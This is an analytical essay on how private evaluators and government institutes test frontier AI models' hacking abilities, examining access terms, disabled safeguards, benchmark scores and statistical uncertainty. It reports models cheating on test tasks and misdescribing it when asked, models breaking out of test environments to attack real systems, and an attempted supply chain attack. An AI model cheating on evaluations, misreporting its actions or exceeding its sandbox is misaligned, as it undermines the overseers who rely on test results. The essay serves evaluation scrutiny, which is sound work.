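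Such admissions deserve more weight than the headline scores, because a company that wanted only to impress would have left them out. The rest of the card may still be unreliable, since a developer can disclose the faults it noticed and miss others. Developers seem unlikely to lie about specific facts, such as the number of tasks and the grading rules, because too many employees and partners would know. Selective reporting is a much more realistic worry, especially for the expert-led trials, where the developer reports two successes without the number of attempts.

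For OpenAI's browser and operating-system trials, an outside test would be more useful than a longer system card. The UK's AISI, for example, tested both Astra models on a simulated company network, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in the abstract that safeguards were disabled. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs. OpenAI could likewise publish the number of runs and successes for its own trials without naming the browser or operating system.

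## Tests by private evaluators working with developers

Before releasing a new model, the large AI developers usually give private testing organisations access to it for a few days. The most prominent of these in cybersecurity is Irregular, a company based in Tel Aviv, which supplied the only outside results in the cyber capability section of OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. Irregular writes its own tasks and grades the answers. But the developer decides which version of the model the tester gets, when, and for how long, and a score can depend heavily on those terms.

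### The terms of access

Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents* (August 2026). In that time it runs at least thousands of simulations on the model due for release and on at least one other model for comparison. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports that Apollo considered the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weak evidence, partly because it had so little time.

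Three days is enough for many short tasks, but a single long attack can take up much of that time. Anthropic found that the runs in which Claude models mistakenly attacked real systems during cyber evaluations each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. A tester who finds a setup fault after a run that long may not have time for another. Evaluators can get more time and access when no release is pending. Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate those same incidents runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and lets METR read transcripts and interview staff, who may share confidential information.

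Irregular gives no dates for its Astra tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is about biological misuse, but it includes a timetable. SecureBio, a nonprofit, received access on 26 October, sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later.

SecureBio's preliminary findings included that the model refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. This was with OpenAI's biological classifiers off, which are separate systems that block prohibited requests and answers. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of these requests. Because SecureBio published the dates, readers can tell that the 2.1% describes an early version, that OpenAI had time to act on the finding, and that SecureBio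 had only a week with the later versions before its final report.

The same test shows why "safeguards disabled" needs a precise meaning. Earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused all of these requests even with the classifiers off, because their safety training still worked. A tester with access only to a version with the classifiers off would have learned nothing about how well the model could do the task. SecureBio also tested a "railfree" version, which had neither kind of safeguard.

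Cyber evaluators do not always get a model with all its safeguards removed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the Claude models involved, which Irregular helped test, ran without classifiers but kept their safety training. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* states that the tested model lacked the cyber mitigations used in the public product. Irregular's Astra assessment has no equivalent statement, and OpenAI (2026) says only that some outside cyber evaluations use lowered safeguards. Refusals could therefore account for some of Astra's failures, but outsiders can't tell how many.

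#### Payment and publication

Irregular calls the developers its "customers". ComplexDiscovery names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as clients of Irregular, and says investors put $80 million into the company in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million. Irregular does not disclose whether OpenAI paid for the Astra assessment.

Under its published terms, SecureBio asks companies to cover the costs of some assessments and accepts no money for others. It promises to disclose in every public report which arrangement applied, and never lets funding depend on the results. Developers may suggest ways to get the best performance from a model, but SecureBio chooses the methods. Developers also see the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings.

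Irregular also publishes its own reports, including *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which appeared on the day of that model's release. It does not explain in them who approves the text. When models reached the real internet from one of its test environments, Irregular waited until the customers concerned had commented before publishing its findings, which it described as respect for their processes. However, its Astra report includes a limit on the model's ability that OpenAI left out of its launch post, so Irregular evidently has some freedom to publish less flattering results.

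#### Stricter rules since August

Those incidents changed how outside evaluators test models. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, then resumed them under conditions set out in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, the test environment must have no internet access. Evaluators should have the model try to break out of the environment before the real test, state in the prompt which targets are in scope, and monitor every run in real time. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests.

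Restricting internet access makes the tests safer but less like a real attack, since attackers use the internet to find tools and information. Anthropic also wants evaluators to confirm beforehand that each challenge has a solution, because models given an impossible task tend to look for a way around its limits. This is a reasonable request for a puzzle but much harder to meet in a test on real products, where nobody knows beforehand whether there is a way in.

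### Why real targets are better evidence

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark of that kind. Each challenge gives the model a real system, such as a phone, database or browser, along with a fixed starting position and a goal. Goals include reaching a phone's contacts starting from its browser and writing a spreadsheet file that makes the program reading it leak memory. Irregular plants no flaw and gives no hint about where to look. To prove success, the model must produce a hidden string that it could only obtain by achieving the goal.

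Capture-the-flag tasks use the same kind of proof, but their flaws are planted deliberately. The solver knows that the code contains a flaw an attacker can reach, and usually has little other code to search. In a real product, the model must search a large amount of code that skilled people have often already examined, and get past defences that the manufacturer built to stop actual attackers. It also has no published solution to remember. If it exploits a new flaw, the maintainer can later confirm that the flaw exists, and other users of the software may be exposed to it.

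Some FrontierCyber challenges instead use old versions of software with known flaws and test only whether the model can build an exploit. Irregular marks these challenges within the benchmark but does not separate them in the Astra results, so the number of solved challenges is not a count of zero-days.

Even when a test uses up-to-date software, the model may find a hint about a flaw. In one earlier test, GPT-5.6 Sol found that the developers of a runtime, a program that runs other programs' code, had added a fix to their source code 55 minutes before the test began. The version under test did not have the fix yet. Sol identified the flaw it corrected and broke out of the runtime's sandbox about five hours after the fix was added. The developers shipped the fix to users four days later. An attacker could do the same, so this skill is dangerous, but it differs from finding a flaw that nobody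 has noticed. According to OpenAI, Irregular tested Astra without access to the public internet, which makes this shortcut much less likely.

Using real systems makes failures harder to interpret, because an unsolved challenge may be beyond the model or may have no solution. Irregular has to predict each challenge's difficulty from factors such as the programming language, the strength of the defences and how closely experts have already studied the code. Real systems also change as their makers update them, so Irregular warns against comparing results unless the models were tested on the same version of the benchmark at the same time. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) in its first assessment and 34 of 226 (15%) when Irregular compared it with Astra.

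### Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra

Irregular tested Astra on FrontierCyber and two other sets of tasks. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* simulates attacks with many stages, and the Atomic Challenges are short tasks that each test one skill. The table combines Irregular's figures with a few that appear only in OpenAI's system card.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |
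| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | None | None |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Atomic, network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

The overall improvement on FrontierCyber is too large to be chance. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 11% to 20% for Sol and 32% to 45% for Astra. The meaning of the difficulty levels is less clear. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol's success rate rose slightly from Easy to Hard. If the difficulty predictions were good, both models' success rates should have fallen at each step. Irregular cautions that its prediction for any single challenge may be wrong, but here whole groups seem to be out of order.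 Astra's 39% success rate on Hard challenges therefore shows little beyond how it did on that group.

In its first assessment of Sol, Irregular reported the success rate with whichever harness worked best. Irregular does not say whether it did the same for Astra, or how many times each challenge was attempted.

Astra's average success rate on the ten multi-stage scenarios was 59%, more than double Sol's, and it solved one scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before. It solved nine of the ten at least once, which is more relevant than the average for an attacker who can keep trying. With only ten scenarios, a few of them can change the average considerably. Sol's first assessment had eleven, possibly because Irregular later disabled the multi-stage scenario in which models had attacked a real website. Sol's average was almost the same both times, at 28% and 27%, so the change probably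 had little effect on the comparison.

Astra solved 20 of the 22 short tasks at least once. The two it never solved must have been in evasion, which means avoiding detection by security and monitoring tools, because it succeeded every time in the other two categories. The models have stopped improving at evasion. GPT-5.5 scored 54%, Sol scored 56% and later 51%, and Astra scored 52%. A model with Astra's other skills would be much more dangerous to a well-monitored company if it could also stay hidden.

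Small differences in the other short tasks are weaker evidence. Sol's scores in all three categories fell by four to six points between its two assessments, so Astra's six-point lead in network attacks could easily come from a change in the set-up or from chance. Astra's 15-point lead in vulnerability research is more convincing.

Irregular also estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token. This estimate reflects only how many tokens each model used, so an attacker's actual saving would depend on the prices OpenAI charges.

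#### The case studies

Irregular describes three of the zero-days that Astra found. The most serious is in a widely used open-source database. Astra built an exploit for it that lets an attacker with network access to the database server run code with the same privileges as the server. Irregular reproduced the flaw in several release lines, including the latest version at the time.

The second flaw is in the JavaScript engine of a common browser. Astra ran its own code inside the affected process, but Irregular had turned off the browser's content sandbox for this challenge, so Astra completed only part of what an attack on an ordinary user would require. The third is the text-message flaw on a phone, which is even less serious.

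Irregular selected all three successes, and it is withholding the product names and technical details while the vendors work on fixes. Readers cannot tell how typical the three are of the 86 solved challenges, or how many zero-days Astra found in all.

#### What "fully hardened" covers

Irregular concludes that Astra's capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI's system card reports this finding under FrontierCyber, next to the seven unsolved Elite challenges, so it appears to rest on the tests against real products rather than on the scenarios or short tasks. Irregular does not define "fully hardened", say how many targets met that description, or say whether they were the seven Elite challenges.

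If they were, the finding is weak evidence that Astra cannot break such targets. A model with a 35% chance of success on each of seven targets would fail on all of them about one time in 20 (0.65<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.05). Some of the seven may also have no solution, and a larger time or token budget might have changed the result. OpenAI still rated the model Critical, relying heavily on its own trials.

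### Tests of Claude and Gemini

Irregular also tests other companies' models. Anthropic and Meta have confirmed that their models reached the internet during Irregular's tests, and Willison (2026) quotes a report that Google confirmed the same about Gemini. These disclosures describe what went wrong but don't include benchmark scores, so they can't be used to compare these models with Astra.

The incidents provide some accidental evidence about real attacks. Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one protected system, and Claude used weak passwords and pages that required no login. Irregular says that the website its models attacked by mistake lacked several common protections and was easy for most frontier models to exploit. The incidents show that these models can break into poorly defended systems, which is much less than the FrontierCyber challenges require.

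Irregular is unusually well placed to compare the companies, because it can give all their models the same tasks in the same week. In its description of FrontierCyber, it reports clear improvements between generations in several model families but doesn't name the models or give their scores. If it published results for every developer's model on one version of the benchmark, with the same budget and safeguard settings, outsiders could check claims that one company's model is ahead of another's.

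## Tests by government institutes

A government institute can compare rival companies' models without having them as customers. The UK's AISI is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US's CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Both test AI models for abilities that could threaten national security, including hacking.

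### Access by agreement

Neither institute began with a legal power to demand access to models. The British government set up AISI in 2023 as a testing body, not a regulator, and developers gave it access voluntarily. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let CAISI's predecessor test their major models before and after release. The US Commerce Department turned that body into CAISI in June 2025 and told it to keep making voluntary agreements with developers.

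Developers that cooperate give the institutes access that no customer can buy, such as to unreleased models with their safeguards disabled. But developers can also refuse access or grant it late, and the public may never find out. If AISI has published nothing about a model, readers can't tell whether the model did badly, the developer refused access or AISI was busy with something else.

The standards a government applies may also be secret. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities, which it is not releasing. Secrecy has some value, because developers can't train a model to pass a test they haven't seen. But it also prevents outsiders from knowing what a good or bad result under the framework means.

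### Comparing models since 2023

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked AI models' hacking ability since 2023. It started with questions in a chat window, then added capture-the-flag tasks and finally cyber ranges. The charts in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* go back to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from November 2022. AISI limited every model to 2.5 million tokens on the easier capture-the-flag tasks and 50 million on the harder ones, which it has used for models released since August 2025.

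A developer's reported score can rise because the model improved or because the developer changed the grader, the budget or the tasks. If those stay the same, a higher score probably means a better model. A long series of results on the same tests also shows when an ability first appeared. No model could complete any of AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them. OpenAI's system cards can't provide such a record, because the company retired most of its older cyber tests in September.

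AISI's test conditions varied within its own series. On the easier tasks, it averaged ten runs for older models and five for GPT-5 and later ones, which makes the newer averages less precise but doesn't bias them. On its main range, it stopped some older models at a tenth of the token budget that newer ones received, so a fair comparison with those models uses the newer models' results at the same smaller budget.

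The bigger difficulty is that the tests become too easy as models improve. Two years before the Mythos Preview evaluation, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Those tasks no longer distinguish one leading model from another. Each time AISI builds a harder test, it starts a new series with no earlier results for comparison.

### Mythos Preview in April and May 2026

AISI had access to Mythos Preview itself. Its most informative test was a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

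The averages overstate how consistently Mythos Preview outperformed Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Its lead came mostly from the three runs it completed.

Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so its failure is only weak evidence that it can't attack the industrial part.

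In the AI Security Institute's (AISI) tests, staff told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network. The range had no active defenders and little of the defensive software that companies commonly install, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it network access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

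#### Three in ten and six in ten

In May AISI tested a newer version of Claude Mythos. This version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Ten attempts are too few to show that the model had become twice as good in a month.

For samples this small, the safest choice is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. Its lower limit for 3 successes in 10 is the success rate at which a model would succeed three or more times only 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit is the rate at which the model would succeed three or fewer times only 2.5% of the time. This gives the following ranges:

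| Version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The intervals overlap across most of their length, but that doesn't prove the two success rates are the same. If the two versions were equally good and nine of their twenty attempts succeeded, chance would split the nine successes six to three, or more unevenly, about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 40 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%, at the usual 5% significance level.

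The May version also did better on Cooling Tower, with three successes to the April version's none. If the April version also had ten attempts there, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 21% of the time. Together, the results from the two ranges make a real improvement likely but provide very little evidence of its size. The three successes on Cooling Tower do show that the May version could complete an attack on that industrial range.

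The two versions may well be the ones that Epoch AI distinguished, the early internal model and the stronger one that Anthropic's partners received.

Press reports of AISI's test of GPT-5.5 also need caution. gentic.news reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert capture-the-flag tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. But AISI's April post gave Mythos Preview 73%. This 4.4-point discrepancy, perhaps because AISI changed the tasks or tested again, is larger than the 2.8-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Reports also differ on whether GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in two or three of ten attempts. At most, these numbers show that the two models are about equal. Such discrepancies are much less likely to explain GPT-5.5's 19-point lead over GPT-5.4.

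#### Attack skill and vulnerability totals

AISI's results supported Anthropic's general claim that Mythos Preview was a step up in hacking ability. Neither those results nor the institutes' other tests described here verified the claim that it had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. A range measures whether a model can get through a particular network. It doesn't show whether a report about FFmpeg or Firefox is correct, how many reports describe the same bug, or how severe the bugs are, so a model could pass every range and still have a badly inflated list of findings.

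In April AISI said it would also track how AI-driven vulnerability searches perform on real systems. That would come closer to testing Anthropic's claim, though someone would still have to check the company's own reports.

### The Zero Energy range

By the end of the year AISI had a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Constantin, the security firm SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) checked the design. The work took five months.

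AISI planted a weak route for models to find in The Last Ones, but not in Zero Energy. It says that Zero Energy's designers threat-modelled the network, working out how an attacker might proceed and arranging the defences accordingly, and that experts then reviewed its security. A model that gets in has therefore found a weakness that the designers and reviewers missed. This makes the test more realistic, but a failure would have been hard to interpret because nobody knew in advance that a way through existed.

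AISI tested three OpenAI models on it and published the results on 1 December 2026:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber rating | High | Critical | Critical |
| Completed runs that solved the range | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| 95% exact interval for the success rate | | 72% to 100% | 74% to 100% |
| Median time | | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost in model usage | | $429 | $168 |

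GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. Even if that run counted as a failure, the lower limit of the model's interval would still be about 62%. Small samples are much less of a problem here than in April because the results are so lopsided. If Sol also had twelve attempts, the upper limit of its interval would be about 26%, far below the lower limits for the two newer models. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

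The success rates don't distinguish the two Astra models, so the range was already too easy for that purpose when AISI first used it. The models still differed in time and cost, with GPT-6.2 Astra needing a little over a third of the time and about 40% of the money. Many headlines quoted the fastest of its twelve runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. A typical run took nearly three times as long.

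Some coverage also compared the five hours taken to pass the test with the five months taken to build it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that these are different tasks. A fair comparison would need skilled people attacking the same network.

The way the models worked seems to have surprised AISI most. It describes "original and experimental security research", in which the models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. This behaviour bears on whether such a model is limited to attacks described in its training data, which matters more for the danger it poses than whether it took five hours or fifteen.

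#### Safeguards and defenders

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged. The test is therefore nearly useless for predicting what an ordinary customer could get the public product to do.

AISI also tested a different version of GPT-6.2 Astra from the one OpenAI released. The tests ran from 10 to 13 November, and the release was on 17 November. Thesis9 cites OpenAI's statement to The Guardian that it launched the model with tighter safeguards for higher-risk security work and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. Such changes affect what the model will agree to do far more than what it can do, so the capability result probably applies to the released model.

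Zero Energy had automated security controls but nobody monitoring them and responding. A real security team might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack, cut off the affected machines and reset passwords. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models could stay hidden, keep their access or do lasting damage. This gap matters because avoiding detection was the one skill in which Irregular found that OpenAI's models had stopped improving.

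The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. AISI notes that this gives the model less to find its way around but fewer places to attack. It can't, for instance, trick an employee into handing over a password.

#### The misconfiguration

AISI set up the range incorrectly, so the models started with more access to internal systems than it had intended. They still had no login credentials. AISI compares their position to "assumed compromise", security testers' term for an exercise that assumes an attacker already has a foothold inside the network.

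Such exercises are common because attackers often get a first foothold through a stolen password or a careless click. The result still has value despite the mistake, because the models had to find their way from that position to their goal through a network with no planted route. But the test can't show that they would have got in from outside, where many of a company's defences are.

The configuration mistake probably does little damage to the comparison between models. AISI describes the extra access as something the models had in general, and if Sol had it too, Sol failed with the same advantage. The mistake matters more for claims about how secure the defeated network was. Real companies often make configuration mistakes, so a range with one is realistic, but readers should describe the test as one against a well-designed network with a mistake in it.

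AISI plans to test the two questions separately in its next version, with one starting point outside the network and another at an existing foothold. If it runs the same two models from outside, the results will show how much the mistake helped.

### Does Zero Energy support the "Critical" rating?

AISI says its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical. OpenAI sets two conditions for that rating, and AISI relies on the second, which concerns carrying out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. According to Thesis9, AISI says the models did this.

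This makes the test a useful addition to OpenAI's own evidence, which was almost all about the first condition, on zero-day exploits. A model needs to meet only one condition to get the rating, so if AISI is right, the rating no longer depends on whether one browser and one operating system count as "many" critical systems.

How well the result fits the definition depends on three terms, and it fits "novel" best. Nobody had planted an answer, the models had no internet access to look one up, and AISI saw them run experiments and build tools. However, a tool the models built may still carry out a familiar kind of attack, and settling that would require going through the attacks step by step.

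Whether the network was "hardened" is more debatable. It followed many standard defensive practices and had passed an expert review, which many real companies' networks could not claim, but it had no security team on duty. OpenAI's definition requires a hardened target and doesn't mention a security team, so AISI's reading is defensible. It also doesn't contradict Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra could not defeat "fully hardened" targets, because Irregular's challenges involved individual products such as browsers and phones. An attacker can often get through a network of well-made products by exploiting how they are connected and configured, without breaking the best-defended one.

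The misconfiguration most weakens the "end-to-end" claim. If an attack starts when the attacker is outside the network, AISI didn't test the first part. OpenAI's browser trial tested something close to that part, and GPT-6 Astra built an exploit that runs commands on a computer when its browser opens a file. A model that can do this and can also cross a network from a foothold seems quite likely to manage the whole attack. However, OpenAI and AISI tested the two abilities separately, and neither test showed the model using both in a single operation. OpenAI's agents did complete a real intrusion at Hugging Face in July, but Astra was not involved.

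On balance, the rating looks better supported than it did in September. The models that OpenAI rates Critical solved the range every time, and the one it rates High never did, as one would expect if the ratings reflect a real difference. But results from one range and three models from one company are far from enough to show where the boundary between High and Critical lies. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", so the lack of defenders in the test isn't evidence that the models can't cope with them.

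The test doesn't yet show whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic. Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones, and OpenAI's Astra models solved Zero Energy. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder but can't quantify the difference. It expects to test other companies' models on Zero Energy.

### Kimi K3 and models that anyone can test

The institutes don't always need a developer's cooperation. In July 2026 they jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), about an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The report compares Kimi K3 with other models on ExploitBench, which OpenAI also uses to test how well models build exploits for known flaws. Its chart shows a 95% confidence interval for each success rate. OpenAI gave no such intervals for the cyber scores in its launch table for Astra.

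When an institute tests a model that anyone can download, the developer can't shorten the test, insist on particular settings or ask to see the report before publication, as with METR's test of DeepSeek-R1. Other laboratories can repeat the institute's test on the same version, because a downloaded file doesn't change.

When AISI tests GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards disabled, it measures a version of the model that few people outside OpenAI can use. But a malicious user can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, so testing one without refusals shows what attackers actually have. Such a test may come too late, though. OpenAI could still change Astra's safeguards after AISI's test, but no developer can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

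Scores on a shared test can also be used to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. The lag is the number of months between when a closed model first reached a score and when an open model matched it. Uncertainty in the open model's score makes this estimate uncertain too. If the best closed models were gaining 5 percentage points a month, a margin of error of 10 points either way would make the lag uncertain by two months either way.

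Such an estimate is limited by the test it is based on. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench in September, so the benchmark cannot measure further improvement. An open-weight model that reaches 100% next year will seem to have caught up with the best closed models of that time, even if they are far more capable. ExploitBench also measures the lag only in exploiting known flaws in one JavaScript engine, and the lag in attacking a network such as Zero Energy could be longer or shorter.

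### How independent the institutes are

The five questions about independence have different answers for the two tests:

| Question | Zero Energy | Kimi K3 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who designed the test? | AISI and SpecterOps, with a design review by the NCSC | Academic researchers designed ExploitBench |
| Who ran it? | AISI | AISI and CAISI |
| Who pays the testers? | The British government | The British and US governments |
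| Who controlled access to the model? | OpenAI | Nobody, once the weights were public |
| Who published the results? | AISI, two weeks after the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra | The two institutes |

AISI is more independent of the developer in who designs, runs and pays for its tests than any private evaluator that describes OpenAI as a customer. The main caveat is that SpecterOps, which helped build the Zero Energy range, has also joined an OpenAI partner programme, so one of the range's designers has a business link with the company whose models AISI tested on it. A significant commercial relationship of this kind would disqualify an evaluator under the standard that the AI Evaluator Forum proposes for evaluators working inside AI companies.

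There is no sign that the link affected the result, and it is hard to see how it could fully explain it. AISI ran the test, and Sol, another OpenAI model, failed. A more realistic worry is that details of the range could reach a developer before a test, even by accident. AISI could address this by stating when SpecterOps joined the programme and who had access to the design. It could also have a second firm with no such link check the network before the next round.

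Governments have interests that could bias their tests. Britain wants AI companies to invest there, and an institute whose purpose is to study dangerous AI benefits when people believe AI is dangerous. The US government has an interest in how a leading Chinese model compares with American ones. Publishing the Kimi K3 assessment jointly helps somewhat, because two governments had to agree on it, but they are close allies. It helps more that anyone can repeat the test.

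When a model is closed, institutes depend on its developer most of all for access. An institute that wants access to the next model has a reason to avoid an unnecessary quarrel with the developer, even though neither pays the other.

In its account of Zero Energy, AISI makes an embarrassing admission about its own set-up, which is a good sign of candour. The account is less informative about whether AISI is free to contradict a developer, because AISI said that the evidence supported the Critical rating OpenAI had already given both models. A harder case would be a model that its developer rates below Critical and that then solves Zero Energy from outside the network. How soon AISI published that result, and in how much detail, would be better evidence of its independence than anything it has published about Astra.

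## Faults that make a test score too high or too low

An independent tester can still publish a score that is too high or too low. Readers need to know which error is more likely, because a fault that lowers scores can invalidate a claim that a model is safe but does little harm to a claim that it is dangerous. A fault that raises scores has the opposite effect.

### Cheating

Models sometimes pass a test by breaking its rules, which makes them look more capable than they are. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic that attempted capture-the-flag tasks without being prompted to cheat. AISI counted an action as cheating if it broke a task's rules about allowed solutions or went outside the task's defined scope as a shortcut to the goal.

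A separate AI model read the full record of each run, including the tested model's reasoning and actions, and marked any cheating. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It also tried the monitor on cheating that people had already found by hand, to estimate how much it missed. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates for 475 runs of each model, from which the approximate number of runs follows:

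| Model | Share of runs with attempted cheating | Runs out of 475 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real, but neighbouring rows are too close to rank. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and suspects that how the developer trains the model matters more. It treats all the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

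These are rates of attempted cheating, and a failed attempt doesn't raise a score. Even if every detected attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded, they would have added at most 12.6 percentage points to its score. The risk of a misleading score is greatest on the hardest tasks, where models almost never succeed without cheating, so one undetected cheat can be mistaken for a major gain in capability.

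#### Asking the model

When AISI asked models whether they had cheated, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some reported the action accurately but said it was permitted, and AISI thinks they may have misunderstood the rules.

The reasoning that models write while they work was not much more helpful, because it often did not mention the cheating. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the study because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

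#### Reading the transcripts

AISI says its staff manually read the transcripts, which record what the model did, for every capability result it publishes. It also says that, to its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results.

When a reviewer finds a run that succeeded by cheating, the tester has to decide how to score it. Suppose a model succeeds in 60 of 100 runs, and the transcripts show that 12 of the 60 successes broke the rules. Counting the 12 as successes gives 60%, counting them as failures gives 48%, and dropping them gives 48 out of 88, or 55%. The model might have solved some of the 12 honestly without the shortcut, so its honest success rate is between 48% and 60%. The tester can narrow this range by closing the shortcut and repeating those runs.

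Evaluators with only a few days before a release don't have time to read every transcript. AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Large automated searches can also miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had got into real systems during cyber tests. The search found three cases but missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic found a fourth case in that set in August while assembling files for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found no other case as serious. The first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which are much easier to spot than a subtle breach of a task's rules.

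A successful test result proves that a model has the capability being tested only if the model succeeded in the way the testers intended. A model that cheats, or that remembers the answer from its training data, has shown some ability, but perhaps not the one in question. This weakens a common argument about tests. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a success "conclusively establishes" a capability, so testers know the model can do at least that much.

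### Token budgets and weak elicitation

Scores are most often too low because the tester stopped the model too early. A token budget caps how much text a model can process and produce in one attempt, and therefore how long it can work. The AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, compared with 2.5 million or 50 million on capture-the-flag tasks. The model was still making progress on the ranges when it reached the limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

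Small token budgets used to matter less because older models soon got stuck and wasted extra tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular and published in March 2026, found that recent models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

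AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, the model would reach 35% with 100 million tokens and 50% with about 650 million. The pattern must eventually break down, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

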